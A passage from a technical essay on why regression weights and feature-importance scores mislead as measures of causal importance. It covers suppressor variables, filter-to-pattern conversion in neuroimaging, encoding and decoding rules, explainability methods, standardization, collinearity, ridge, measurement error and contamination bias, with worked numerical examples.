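The least-squares formula gives the same answer. Let s and d be independent, each with variance 1. The covariances of the two readings with the cargo are 1 and 0. The covariance matrix of the readings has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives weights of (1, −1). Dropping x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.5, so exact prediction requires x₂.

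The loaded weight is a collider, a common effect of the cargo and the lorry. Among lorries with the same loaded weight, those that are heavier when empty must carry less cargo. The coefficient of −1 reflects this association.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which patients eat breakfast before a diabetes blood test, against their doctor's instructions. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 per unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes. Under the paper's settings, a least-squares predictor of diabetes gives glucose a coefficient of about 0.017 and carbohydrates a coefficient of about −0.007, and including carbohydrates raises R² from 0.50 to 0.67. A doctor should consider both glucose and carbohydrate intake, because a high glucose reading is less alarming after a large breakfast. But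 someone who read the negative coefficient as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Suppressors are probably common, since many measurements have a baseline that differs between people. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. They make the same point about hiring models, where a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature.

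### A weight twice as large on the empty channel

Much of the work on this problem comes from neuroimaging. Researchers train a classifier to tell from brain recordings which of two conditions a person is in, such as imagining moving the left or right hand, and then map the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, argue that readers of such maps wrongly take a large weight to mean that the brain region is involved. If one sensor picks up a brain signal and the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, the classifier needs both to isolate the brain signal. Two non-zero weights therefore show only that at least one of the two sensors carries the signal.

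Their main example has two channels and two equally common classes. The average of channel 1 is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Within each class, the channels are Gaussian with covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The best classifier for such data, linear discriminant analysis, has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 0.063, so the weights are (0.45, 0.90)/0.063, which is proportional to (1, 2). Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, although its distribution is the same in both classes.

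This happens because the two channels share noise. Within a class, channel 1 tends to be 2 units lower for each unit increase in channel 2 (−0.30/0.15 = −2), so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels the shared noise and reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. Channel 2 alone had a correlation of 0.04 in the sample, and its true correlation is zero.

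Channel 2's weight is large partly because the channel varies much less than channel 1. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation gives 1.8 for channel 1 and 0.8 for channel 2, which puts them in the right order but leaves channel 2 far from zero. With more channels, even the order can be wrong. If two channels record s + d, each with a little separate noise, and a third records only d, the predictor splits the weight for the signal between the first two. They get about 0.5 each, or 0.7 after the same scaling, and the third gets about −1.

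### Turning filters into patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. The filter is the weight vector w, which extracts an estimate of the signal from the features: ŝ = wᵀx. The pattern a runs in the opposite direction and describes how strongly each feature carries that estimate:

x = aŝ + ε

Here ε is everything in the features that is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = wᵀx, the left-hand side equals Cov(X,X)w, and so

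a = Cov(X,X)w / Var(ŝ)

A filter therefore has exactly one matching pattern. (With several outputs, one multiplies by the inverse of their covariance matrix instead of dividing by a variance.)

In the two-channel example, the covariance matrix has to cover both classes together. The difference between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, which becomes 3.27. Multiplying by the weights (1, 2) gives

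channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of ŝ is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows that only channel 1 carries the signal.

Least-squares weights are Cov(X,X)⁻¹Cov(X,Y), so the conversion, which multiplies them by Cov(X,X), gives back Cov(X,Y), the covariance of each feature with the outcome. A pattern from least squares is therefore no more informative than looking at each feature separately. The conversion is more useful when the model was fitted with a penalty or a different loss function, or when an algorithm extracted the signal without a measured outcome. It also applies to the internal activations of language models.

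Haufe and colleagues tested filters and patterns on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression on each dataset and correlated the resulting maps with the true location of the signal.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
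|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from any of these models | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights hardly changed between datasets, so a significance test would have found them significant. Penalties made the weights resemble the signal more closely, but Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on this, because a sparse filter can extract a signal using only a few of the many channels that contain it. The simple covariance of each channel with the class did about as well as the patterns.

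They found a similar contrast in real scalp recordings of a man resting with his eyes closed. They extracted five rhythms and tested how well a single brain source could account for each rhythm's pattern and filter. The fits had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. The filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head even for rhythms that came from the back.

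A pattern still describes only an association. In the earlier proxy example, X has a large entry in the pattern although it has no effect on Y, and a consequence of Y would have one too. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern for one brain process also highlights the channels of any process correlated with it, and that data analysis cannot reveal why the two are correlated. The pattern's accuracy also depends on the filter, since noise left in ŝ appears in the pattern.

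Their paper opens with a surgeon deciding where to cut. Patterns would help the surgeon rule out places where the signal is absent. But the surgeon needs to know what removing tissue would do, and a region can carry a signal without contributing to the function that the signal accompanies.

### Three causal accounts of the same weights

The lorry data could also have arisen another way. Let Y be the energy a person's body stores, x₁ the energy they eat and x₂ the energy they burn, each measured from its average. Then Y = x₁ − x₂ is a structural equation, and eating more does raise Y. Suppose large people burn more and also eat more, by the same amount. If d is body size and s is other influences on eating, then x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, as before. Or suppose body size plays no role but exercise makes people hungry, so they eat one extra unit for every unit they burn. Then x₁ = x₂ + s, which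 produces the same data.

| Causal account | Equations | Effect on Y of raising x₁ by 1 | Effect on Y of raising x₂ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing lorries | x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, Y = s | 0 | 0 |
| Diet, with body size affecting eating and burning | x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, Y = x₁ − x₂ | +1 | −1 |
| Diet, with exercise causing hunger | x₂ = d, x₁ = x₂ + s, Y = x₁ − x₂ | +1 | 0 |

In every case the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The weights equal the effects when body size drives both food eaten and energy burned. If exercise causes hunger instead, the pattern equals the total effects, because the extra food cancels the energy burned. For the lorries, neither matches the effects, which are both zero because tampering with either reading doesn't change the cargo.

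Haufe and colleagues' examples of suppressors have the same structure as the lorry example. In their 2026 paper, they note that intervening on either feature in these examples would not affect the outcome, and they call it irresponsible to base recommendations about the real outcome on what changes a model's output. They are right about measurements of something that already exists, such as brain signals or blood markers. But a feature with a large weight and no correlation with the outcome can still affect it. Burning more energy reduces the amount stored if eating stays the same, even though the two are uncorrelated across people.

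The 2013 paper notes that the direction of causation matters. In most neuroimaging studies, researchers control what a person sees and measure brain activity. In optogenetics, they control brain activity with light and measure behaviour, so the model that predicts behaviour from brain activity is the one that explains the measurements.

### Which causal conclusions the two kinds of model allow

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) turned this observation into a set of rules. An encoding model predicts each brain feature from the experimental condition, and a feature is relevant for encoding if it depends on the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from all the features, and a feature is relevant for decoding if it still improves the prediction once the others are known. If all variables are jointly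 Gaussian, a non-zero entry in a least-squares pattern corresponds to relevance for encoding, and a non-zero weight corresponds to relevance for decoding.

The rules depend on whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. In a stimulus-based experiment, researchers choose at random what to show people and then record their brain activity. The activity cannot have caused the stimulus, and randomisation rules out common causes. In a response-based experiment, the brain activity comes first and the researchers predict what the person does next, such as which hand they move. Because nobody has randomised the activity, a hidden variable may affect both it and the response. Predicting an outcome from its possible causes, as in most of the examples so far, resembles the response-based case.

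Weichwald and colleagues show with two counterexamples for each type of experiment that a decoding model alone settles nothing. Take a stimulus S and two brain features:

- If S → X₁ ← X₂, then X₂ is relevant for decoding because it helps to remove noise from X₁, but the stimulus does not affect it. X₂ is a suppressor.
- If S → X₁ → X₂, then X₂ is an effect of the stimulus but is irrelevant for decoding, because X₁ already contains everything X₂ could add.

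For a response R, let H be a hidden variable:

- If X₂ → X₁ ← H → R, then X₁ and X₂ are both relevant for decoding, but neither causes the response. X₁ is a proxy for H, and X₂ removes noise from the proxy.
- If X₂ → X₁ → R, then X₂ causes the response but is irrelevant for decoding. This is the same chain as practice, skill and exam marks.

Encoding models do better, and knowing a feature's relevance in both models allows further conclusions.

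| Relevant for encoding? | Relevant for decoding? | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | unknown | effect of the stimulus | possibly a cause of the response |
| no | unknown | not an effect | not a cause |
| unknown | yes or no | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| yes | yes | effect, direct or indirect | possibly a cause |
| yes | no | indirect effect only | not a direct cause |
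| no | yes | not an effect, but provides context | not a cause, but provides context |
| no | no | neither an effect nor context | neither a cause nor context |

They call what a suppressor contributes "context." An effect is "direct" only relative to the measured features, so it may still pass through a variable nobody measured.

No entry in the response-based column shows that a feature is a cause. Weichwald and colleagues discuss a claim that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, improves memory by influencing the hippocampus. If this is true, amygdala activity should be related to memory, but not once hippocampal activity is known. Finding both patterns would show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory, because the same patterns could arise if the hippocampus influences the amygdala instead.

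In a stimulus-based experiment of their own, they used the combined rules to separate direct from indirect effects, which the encoding model alone could not have done. They recorded brain activity in 18 men who followed on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Comparing the two kinds of model, they concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms in sensorimotor or visual areas, and that other regions, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded only because these rhythms changed.

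The rules assume that researchers can detect every dependence in the data, which is difficult in a small study. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that no two influences cancel exactly. The diet example with body size violates this assumption. Energy burned is uncorrelated with energy stored but relevant for decoding, so the rules wrongly classify it as context rather than a cause. Exact cancellation may be rare in nature, but near-cancellation is enough to mislead researchers. If the effect of energy burned were −0.9 instead of −1, its correlation with the outcome would be only about 0.1, and a study of 100 people would usually fail to detect it.

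### Explanation methods on data with suppressors

Most people interpret a complicated model with explanation methods, which assign each feature an importance score, rather than reading the raw weights. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested many of these methods on 100 sets of 64-pixel images, with a signal and a distractor placed as in the earlier simulation. They trained linear classifiers and scored each method on how well it ranked the pixels that carried the signal above the others, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

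With a strong signal, the classifiers were almost always right, but many of the explanations were poor. LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, levelled off at a score of about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the model gets. SHAP did moderately well. Patterns and methods derived from them came close to 1. Some methods, including permutation importance, rated the corner containing only the distractor as more important than the corner containing only the signal.

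Under the test, a feature is important only if it is associated with the class. Patterns measure exactly this association, so their success is not surprising. Permutation importance instead measures how much the model relies on each feature, and does so correctly. In the lorry example, shuffling the empty weights raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling the loaded weights raises it to 4, so the model relies on both. The scores mislead only users who take them as information about the cargo, but many users want that kind of information.

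In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the scores in a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. LIME, permutation importance and the standard form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the features' noise is correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to a case that would reverse the prediction, always change the suppressor along with the informative feature. A patient who received such an explanation might try to change something that has no bearing on the disease. The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all take the correlations between features into account. They include the pattern and M-plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature.

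Suppressors also make it harder to detect models that rely on spurious correlations. An image classifier may rely on a watermark that appears more often in one class, and it would then fail on images where that pattern doesn't hold. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can also get a high importance score purely as a suppressor, and that the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

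One proposed remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, combined five ways of doing this with 16 explanation methods. Three of the five brought the average score almost up to the level for images with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied widely between explanation methods and between models. The lorry example suggests why the remedy is incomplete. Sphering, one of the three better techniques, replaces the two readings with (2s + d)/√5 and (2d − s)/√5. These are uncorrelated, with best weights of 0.89 and −0.45. The second weight is now half the size of the first instead of equal to it, but the second feature is no longer just the lorry's empty weight, because sphering has mixed some of the cargo into it.

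Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended patterns to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then converts its weights into a pattern using the training data near that case. They illustrate it with two signals and a distractor:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
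x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). x₃ has a non-zero weight near almost any case. In a simulation, LIME and two other methods gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

On larger test images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on two non-linear tasks, except when shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background. In that version, it did no better than simple edge detectors that ignore the model, and sometimes did worse. It did better on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the correct answers. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't be done when the answers are unknown. PatternLocal also needs training data that resemble each case, and Gjølbye and colleagues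 describe its maps as suggestive, not definitive.

Any method that scores features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, like the two coin flips described earlier. Martin and Haufe therefore still consider features in combination, but they replace ordinary Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, with cc-Shapley values. These measure how much a feature adds when someone sets the other features to certain values, rather than when the others are observed at those values. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates then get a score of zero, because setting a patient's glucose cuts its link to both diabetes and breakfast.

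This requires a causal graph, and the result is still not a list of features that could be changed to affect the outcome. For example, glucose keeps its high positive score, although in this model it is a consequence of diabetes, like the tumour marker described earlier.

### How often suppressors get large weights

All these examples were built to contain suppressors. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, asked how often the problem arises with real noise. They used five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, and kept 38 usable channels. They split the recording into trials, labelled each trial A or B at random, and added an artificial signal to some of the channels in the A trials. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that received it,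 trained two kinds of linear classifier, and ranked the channels by the size of their weights.

Channels without a signal sometimes ranked high, mainly when the signal was weak. They seldom appeared in the top ten, and these errors disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each channel separately, by contrast, produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal.

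This is a useful correction, but the evidence comes from one patient. The signal was added to channels at random, without regard to how the noise was correlated, whereas Haufe and colleagues deliberately placed a distractor six times as strong as the signal on top of it in their simulation. The top-ten result also follows partly from the design, because when most of the 38 channels carry a signal, few others could be ranked in the top ten by mistake.

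The type of classifier probably matters as well. With only 116 trials and about 38,000 numbers per trial, the classifiers needed strong penalties on large weights. A ridge penalty of strength λ changes the weights in the lorry example from (1, −1) to a multiple of (1 + λ, −1). As λ grows, the suppressor's relative weight shrinks and the weights approach the pattern (1, 0), but predictions become less accurate. This would also explain why the ridge weights came closest to the true signal in Haufe and colleagues' simulation. With more data, the best penalty for prediction usually becomes weaker, so the suppressor's weight increases again.

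Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is hard to know which situation a given dataset is in, and suggest comparing the weights with tests of the individual features.

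## What else sets the size of a coefficient: units, spread, overlap and measurement error

A ranking by coefficient can mislead even without proxies, consequences of the outcome or suppressors. Suppose every feature in a model causes the outcome, nothing confounds them and none of them affects another. If the linear form is right, each coefficient equals its feature's total effect per unit. The order of the coefficients still depends on the size of each unit, and in real data also on how much the features vary, how strongly they are correlated and how accurately they were measured.

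### Units and standard deviations

Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives the example of a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 if it is in millimetres and 1549 if it is in miles. All three slopes describe the same line, with the same predictions and p-value. Height could therefore come first or last in a ranking of raw coefficients, depending on the unit.

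The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation. The new coefficient is the old one times the standard deviation, so it gives the expected difference in the outcome for a typical difference in the feature. Many analysts also divide the outcome by its standard deviation, which rescales every coefficient equally and doesn't change their order. Gelman divides each feature by two standard deviations, because a yes/no feature that splits the population evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from no to yes is a change of two standard deviations.

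He applies this to a 1992 survey of American voters, with party identification on a seven-point scale as the outcome. In the raw model, the coefficient is −0.98 for being black and 0.49 for each point on a scale of the parents' party identification. Two standard deviations on the parents' scale equal 3.4 points, so the rescaled coefficient is 1.66, which is larger in magnitude than the coefficient for being black.

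The coefficient on income even changes sign, from −0.43 to 0.41, though the two models make identical predictions. The model includes the product of income and political ideology, so the coefficient on income is the slope for someone whose ideology is zero. The raw scale runs from 1 to 7, so nobody has an ideology of zero. Gelman's procedure also subtracts each feature's average, so zero then represents a person of average ideology.

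Standardizing removes the dependence on units but makes the coefficient depend on how much the feature varies. For example, each extra kilogram of fertilizer A might add 5 kilograms to a plot's yield, and each extra kilogram of fertilizer B might add 1. If the amount of A that farmers use has a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms and the amount of B has a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, the standardized coefficients, in kilograms of yield, are 0.5 for A and 1 for B. B ranks first, although a kilogram of A adds five times as much yield.

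In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) object to standardized coefficients as measures of effect because they multiply the effect by the feature's spread, which depends on the group studied. If farmers in the next valley vary more in their use of fertilizer A, its standardized coefficient is larger there, even though the fertilizer works the same way in both valleys. Standardized coefficients can therefore differ between studies that found the same effect, or match when the effects were different.

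Standardized coefficients have had defenders since Sewall Wright, who used them when he invented path analysis. Grace and Bollen (2005), in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, cite an argument by Hargens that standardized coefficients are appropriate when the theory concerns how much variables vary. In the fertilizer example, B is the better answer to why some plots yield more than others, because it accounts for four times as much of the variance as A. The spread also shows how far an intervention would extrapolate. One more kilogram of A is ten standard deviations, far outside anything the farmers have tried, so its effect may not stay at 5 per kilogram. Gelman recommends standardizing by default for reading a regression table, but says it does not solve problems of causality.

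Grace and Bollen propose dividing by a "relevant range" that the researcher chooses and states. They illustrate this with data on plant cover at 90 burned sites in California, with some of the correlations altered for the example. In their causal model, one unit of fire severity lowers cover by 7.32 percentage points, and one metre of elevation raises it by 0.050. Per standard deviation of each predictor, the effects are −0.386 and 0.414 standard deviations of cover. Over the ranges they chose, cover falls by about 51 points across 7 units of severity and rises by about 59 across 1,165 metres of elevation. They conclude that cover is about equally sensitive to the two. A reader who thinks the range for severity should be narrower can recalculate the effect, which is harder when the sample's standard deviation sets the scale. For an intervention, the relevant range is the change that someone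 could make.

### Causes that everyone shares

A cause that hardly varies can have a very large effect but predict almost nothing. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it could not explain why one smoker fell ill and another did not. Because smoking would be constant in that population, least squares could not estimate a coefficient for it.

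Shalizi gives the formula behind this. If Y = aX + noise, the share of the outcome's variance that X predicts is

R² = a²Var(X) / (a²Var(X) + Var(noise))

which goes to zero as the variance of X does, whatever the effect a. Let exposure add 2 to the outcome, and let the noise have variance 1.

| Share of people exposed | R² | Standardized coefficient | Fall in the average outcome if exposure ended |
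|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.06 | 2.00 |

The standardized coefficients here are also divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Further down the table, exposure predicts the outcome less well, but removing it does more good. The raw coefficient is 2 in every row but becomes harder to estimate. With 99.9% exposure, a study of 1,000 people would include on average one unexposed person.

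Rose concluded that the causes of individual cases of a disease can differ from the causes of its rate in a population, and that finding the causes of the rate requires comparing populations. He compared the blood pressures of Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. The whole distribution was higher in London, so whatever made one civil servant's blood pressure higher than another's may not explain the gap between the two groups. Training a predictor only on Londoners gives it no data on that gap.

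### Overlapping features

When features are correlated, their individual coefficients are hard to estimate by least squares. Shalizi describes an extreme case in which a dataset contains people's weight in both pounds and kilograms. Since the weight in pounds is 2.2 times the weight in kilograms, subtracting 1 from the coefficient on pounds and adding 2.2 to the coefficient on kilograms changes no prediction. Infinitely many pairs of coefficients therefore fit equally well, including pairs in which either one is zero, negative or huge.

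If the overlap is strong but imperfect, there is a single best pair, but it takes a lot of data to find. The variance of an estimated coefficient is

Var(β̂ⱼ) = σ² / (n · Var(Xⱼ)) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

where σ² is the variance of the prediction error, n is the number of cases and Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variance that the other features linearly predict. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. With two features that have a correlation of 0.95, it is 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10, so the standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be without overlap.

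Overlap between features can reverse the sign of an estimated coefficient. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a true effect of 0.3, the noise has variance 1, and the sample contains 100 cases. Each coefficient then has a standard error of 0.32, which is larger than the effect. In about a third of samples, one of the two coefficients comes out negative. When one coefficient is overestimated, the other is usually underestimated by a similar amount. The sum of the two therefore has a standard error of only 0.10 around its true value of 0.6, so the data show clearly that the pair matters but give little information about each feature's separate effect.

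The wrong signs in earlier examples came from mediators and hidden causes, and they would persist in an infinite sample. Wrong signs caused by overlap become rarer as the sample grows, and with 1,000 cases instead of 100, they would appear in about 0.3% of samples. An analyst can check for instability by refitting the model on random resamples of the data, but a coefficient that is stable across resamples may still be wrong for one of the other reasons.

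Ranking features by statistical significance has the same problem. A t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, so, as Shalizi points out, it tends to be larger for features that vary a lot and overlap little with the others, neither of which has anything to do with how strongly a feature influences the outcome. Every coefficient in a model can be insignificant even when the model as a whole predicts well.

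There is also no neutral way to divide predictive value among overlapping features. In Grace and Bollen's wildfire data, elevation, stand age and fire severity together explain 32.6% of the variance in plant cover. The portions that each explains beyond the other two add up to only 17.3%. The remaining 15.3% is shared, and assigning it to any one feature requires a theory of how the features affect one another.

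Importance scores computed from a fitted model differ in how they handle the overlap. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to requiring that the scores add up to the variance of the predictions. For the predictor X₁ + X₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the predictions have a variance of only 0.1. Under that requirement, each feature would get a score of 0.05, compared with 1 if the features were independent. Yet raising either feature alone by one unit still raises the prediction by one unit, which matters if someone later controls the two features separately.

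Zhu and Apley also criticize scores that shuffle a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. These scores understate the importance of correlated features, for much the same reason that dropping one of them barely hurts the predictions. Unrestricted shuffling avoids this, but it creates combinations unlike any in the training data, where a complicated model's predictions may be erratic. Their own method adds up the model's responses to small changes that stay close to real cases. For a linear predictor it gives the square of the standardized coefficient, so it removes the distortion from overlap but still depends on spread.

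### How ridge regression divides the credit

Ridge regression deals with unstable coefficients by adding a penalty. It minimises

mean squared error + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to the size of the coefficients, it depends on the units. A height in miles needs a huge coefficient, which ridge would shrink severely, while a height in millimetres would escape almost untouched. Analysts therefore usually standardize the features first, which brings back the dependence on spread.

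Suppose a cause with an effect of 1 appears in the data twice, as two identical columns, next to an independent cause with an effect of 0.7. All three columns have variance 1. The predictions depend only on the sum of the two duplicate coefficients, which should be about 1. Putting everything on one column costs a penalty of 1² = 1, and splitting it evenly costs 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With a small penalty, ridge therefore gives each copy a coefficient of about 0.5, and the weaker cause ranks first with about 0.7. Ten copies would get about 0.1 each. (The lasso penalizes absolute values instead of squares and often keeps one of several similar features and drops the rest.)

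Exact copies of a feature are easy to spot and delete, but questionnaires and medical records contain many near-copies, such as several questions about the same habit. Adding up the coefficients within each group of near-copies recovers the effect of the underlying cause, provided the analyst knows which features record the same thing.

Ridge also shifts part of a cause's coefficient to harmless features correlated with it. Suppose A has an effect of 1, H has no effect, and the two have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. With enough data, least squares would correctly give them coefficients of 1 and 0. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gives them about 0.64 and 0.31, however large the sample. Under the same penalty, an independent cause with an effect of 0.3 would get 0.27 and rank below H.

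In return, the coefficients are far more stable. In the earlier example of two overlapping causes with effects of 0.3, the same penalty reduces the chance that one of them has the wrong sign from about a third to about 1%. Ridge in effect assumes that similar features should have similar weights. That was true of those two causes but not of A and H, and choosing λ by predictive accuracy does not test it.

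### Noisy measurements

So far the features have been accurate records of the causes. Suppose instead that Y = C + noise, where the cause C has variance 1, and that the data contain only two imperfect traces of it:

R = C + error (variance 1)
P = C + error (variance 0.1)

R is the official measurement of the cause, and P is a harmless by-product. For example, C could be how much a person smokes, R their own report of it, and P their blood level of a substance the body makes from nicotine.

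The best linear estimate of C weights each trace by its precision, the inverse of its error variance. The precisions are 1 for R and 10 for P, and the inverse of C's own variance adds another 1, for a total of 12. The weights are 1/12 = 0.083 for R and 10/12 = 0.833 for P. The by-product, P, gets ten times the weight of the recorded cause, R, although filtering the by-product from the blood would not change the outcome and smoking less would change it by 1 per unit. These weights would be the same in an infinite sample, unlike the unstable coefficients of overlapping features.

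If R were the only feature, its coefficient would be Cov(R, Y)/Var(R) = 1/2. In general, the coefficient of a cause that is unrelated to the other features equals its true effect times the reliability of its measurement, which is the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the real quantity. A cause with an effect of 1 and a reliability of 0.4 therefore ranks below a perfectly measured cause with an effect of 0.6. Measurement error thus lowers the rank of causes that are hard to measure, such as diet or stress, relative to those that are easy to measure, such as age.

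For prediction, none of this is an error. Shalizi mentions studies of test scores that measure family income by asking the children, and he still calls it "crazy" to demand that features contain no noise. If a school will have only the children's guesses when it makes predictions, the right weight is the one fitted to those guesses.

When a confounder is measured with error, adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with the familiar example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, where temperature is the confounder. In 120 simulated days, sales and deaths have a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature lowers it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot each day felt lowers it only to 0.33, which is still highly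 significant. The ratings have a reliability of 0.40, which is typical of a single question in psychology. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a spurious association 92% of the time.

A short calculation shows how much bias remains. Let ρ be the correlation between a feature and the true confounder, and r the reliability of the confounder's measurement. Adjusting for the measurement leaves a share

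(1 − r) / (1 − ρ²r)

of the original bias in the feature's coefficient. With ρ = 0.7 and r = 0.4, about 75% of the bias remains. Even at a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists generally accept as good, about a third remains.

Larger samples make the false conclusions more frequent. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test would wrongly indicate that a feature contributes something beyond the confounder when it contributes nothing. This error should occur 5% of the time. The second column of the table gives the confounder's correlation with both the feature and the outcome, and the reliabilities apply to both the feature and the confounder.

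| Cases | Correlation | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The confounding weakens from row to row, but the error rates mostly rise, because even a small leftover bias is detectable in a large sample. The rates are highest at middling reliabilities, usually between 0.3 and 0.7, because the test detects nothing when the measurements are nearly pure noise, and the adjustment works when they are nearly perfect.

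Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models that include the measurement error explicitly. The size of that error must be estimated from repeated measurements or assumed. Shalizi is more sceptical and calls the assumptions behind the standard corrections "hopelessly demanding", since they require well-behaved errors with a known variance. Westfall and Yarkoni also suggest a more modest use of the models, which is to find out how reliably the confounder would have to be measured for the association to hold. A reader can then judge whether a single survey question could be that reliable.

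### Effects that differ between people

A coefficient is one number, but the effect of a feature may vary from person to person. Suppose two schools of equal size each choose pupils at random for tutoring. Tutoring raises test scores by 10 points in the first school and has no effect in the second, so the average effect is 5 points. If the first school tutors 5% of its pupils and the second tutors 50%, a regression that adjusts for school gives tutoring a coefficient of only 1.6.

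Least squares weights each school's effect by the school's size times the variance of the feature within it. A yes/no feature with a share p of yeses has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 in the first school and 0.25 in the second, so the first school, where the tutoring is effective, gets 16% of the weight. This weighting makes the estimate more precise, because an even split gives the most informative comparison between tutored and untutored pupils, while a school that tutors everyone gives no comparison at all. But the coefficient then mostly describes the groups in which the feature varied, which may not be the groups an intervention would reach.

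This coefficient is at least an average of real effects of tutoring, with positive weights. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed when one regression contains several treatments, even if researchers assigned all of them at random within each group. The coefficient on one treatment then generally also depends on the effects of the others.

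They illustrate this with a simplified version of Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned kindergartners to small classes, regular classes with a full-time teaching aide, or regular classes without one. Their version has two schools with equal numbers of pupils.

| | Small class | Aide | Regular class | Effect of small class | Effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 0 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
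| School 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

Small classes have no effect on anyone, but a regression of scores on the two treatments and the school gives small classes a coefficient of −0.47, about half the size of the aide's effect in School 1 and with the opposite sign.

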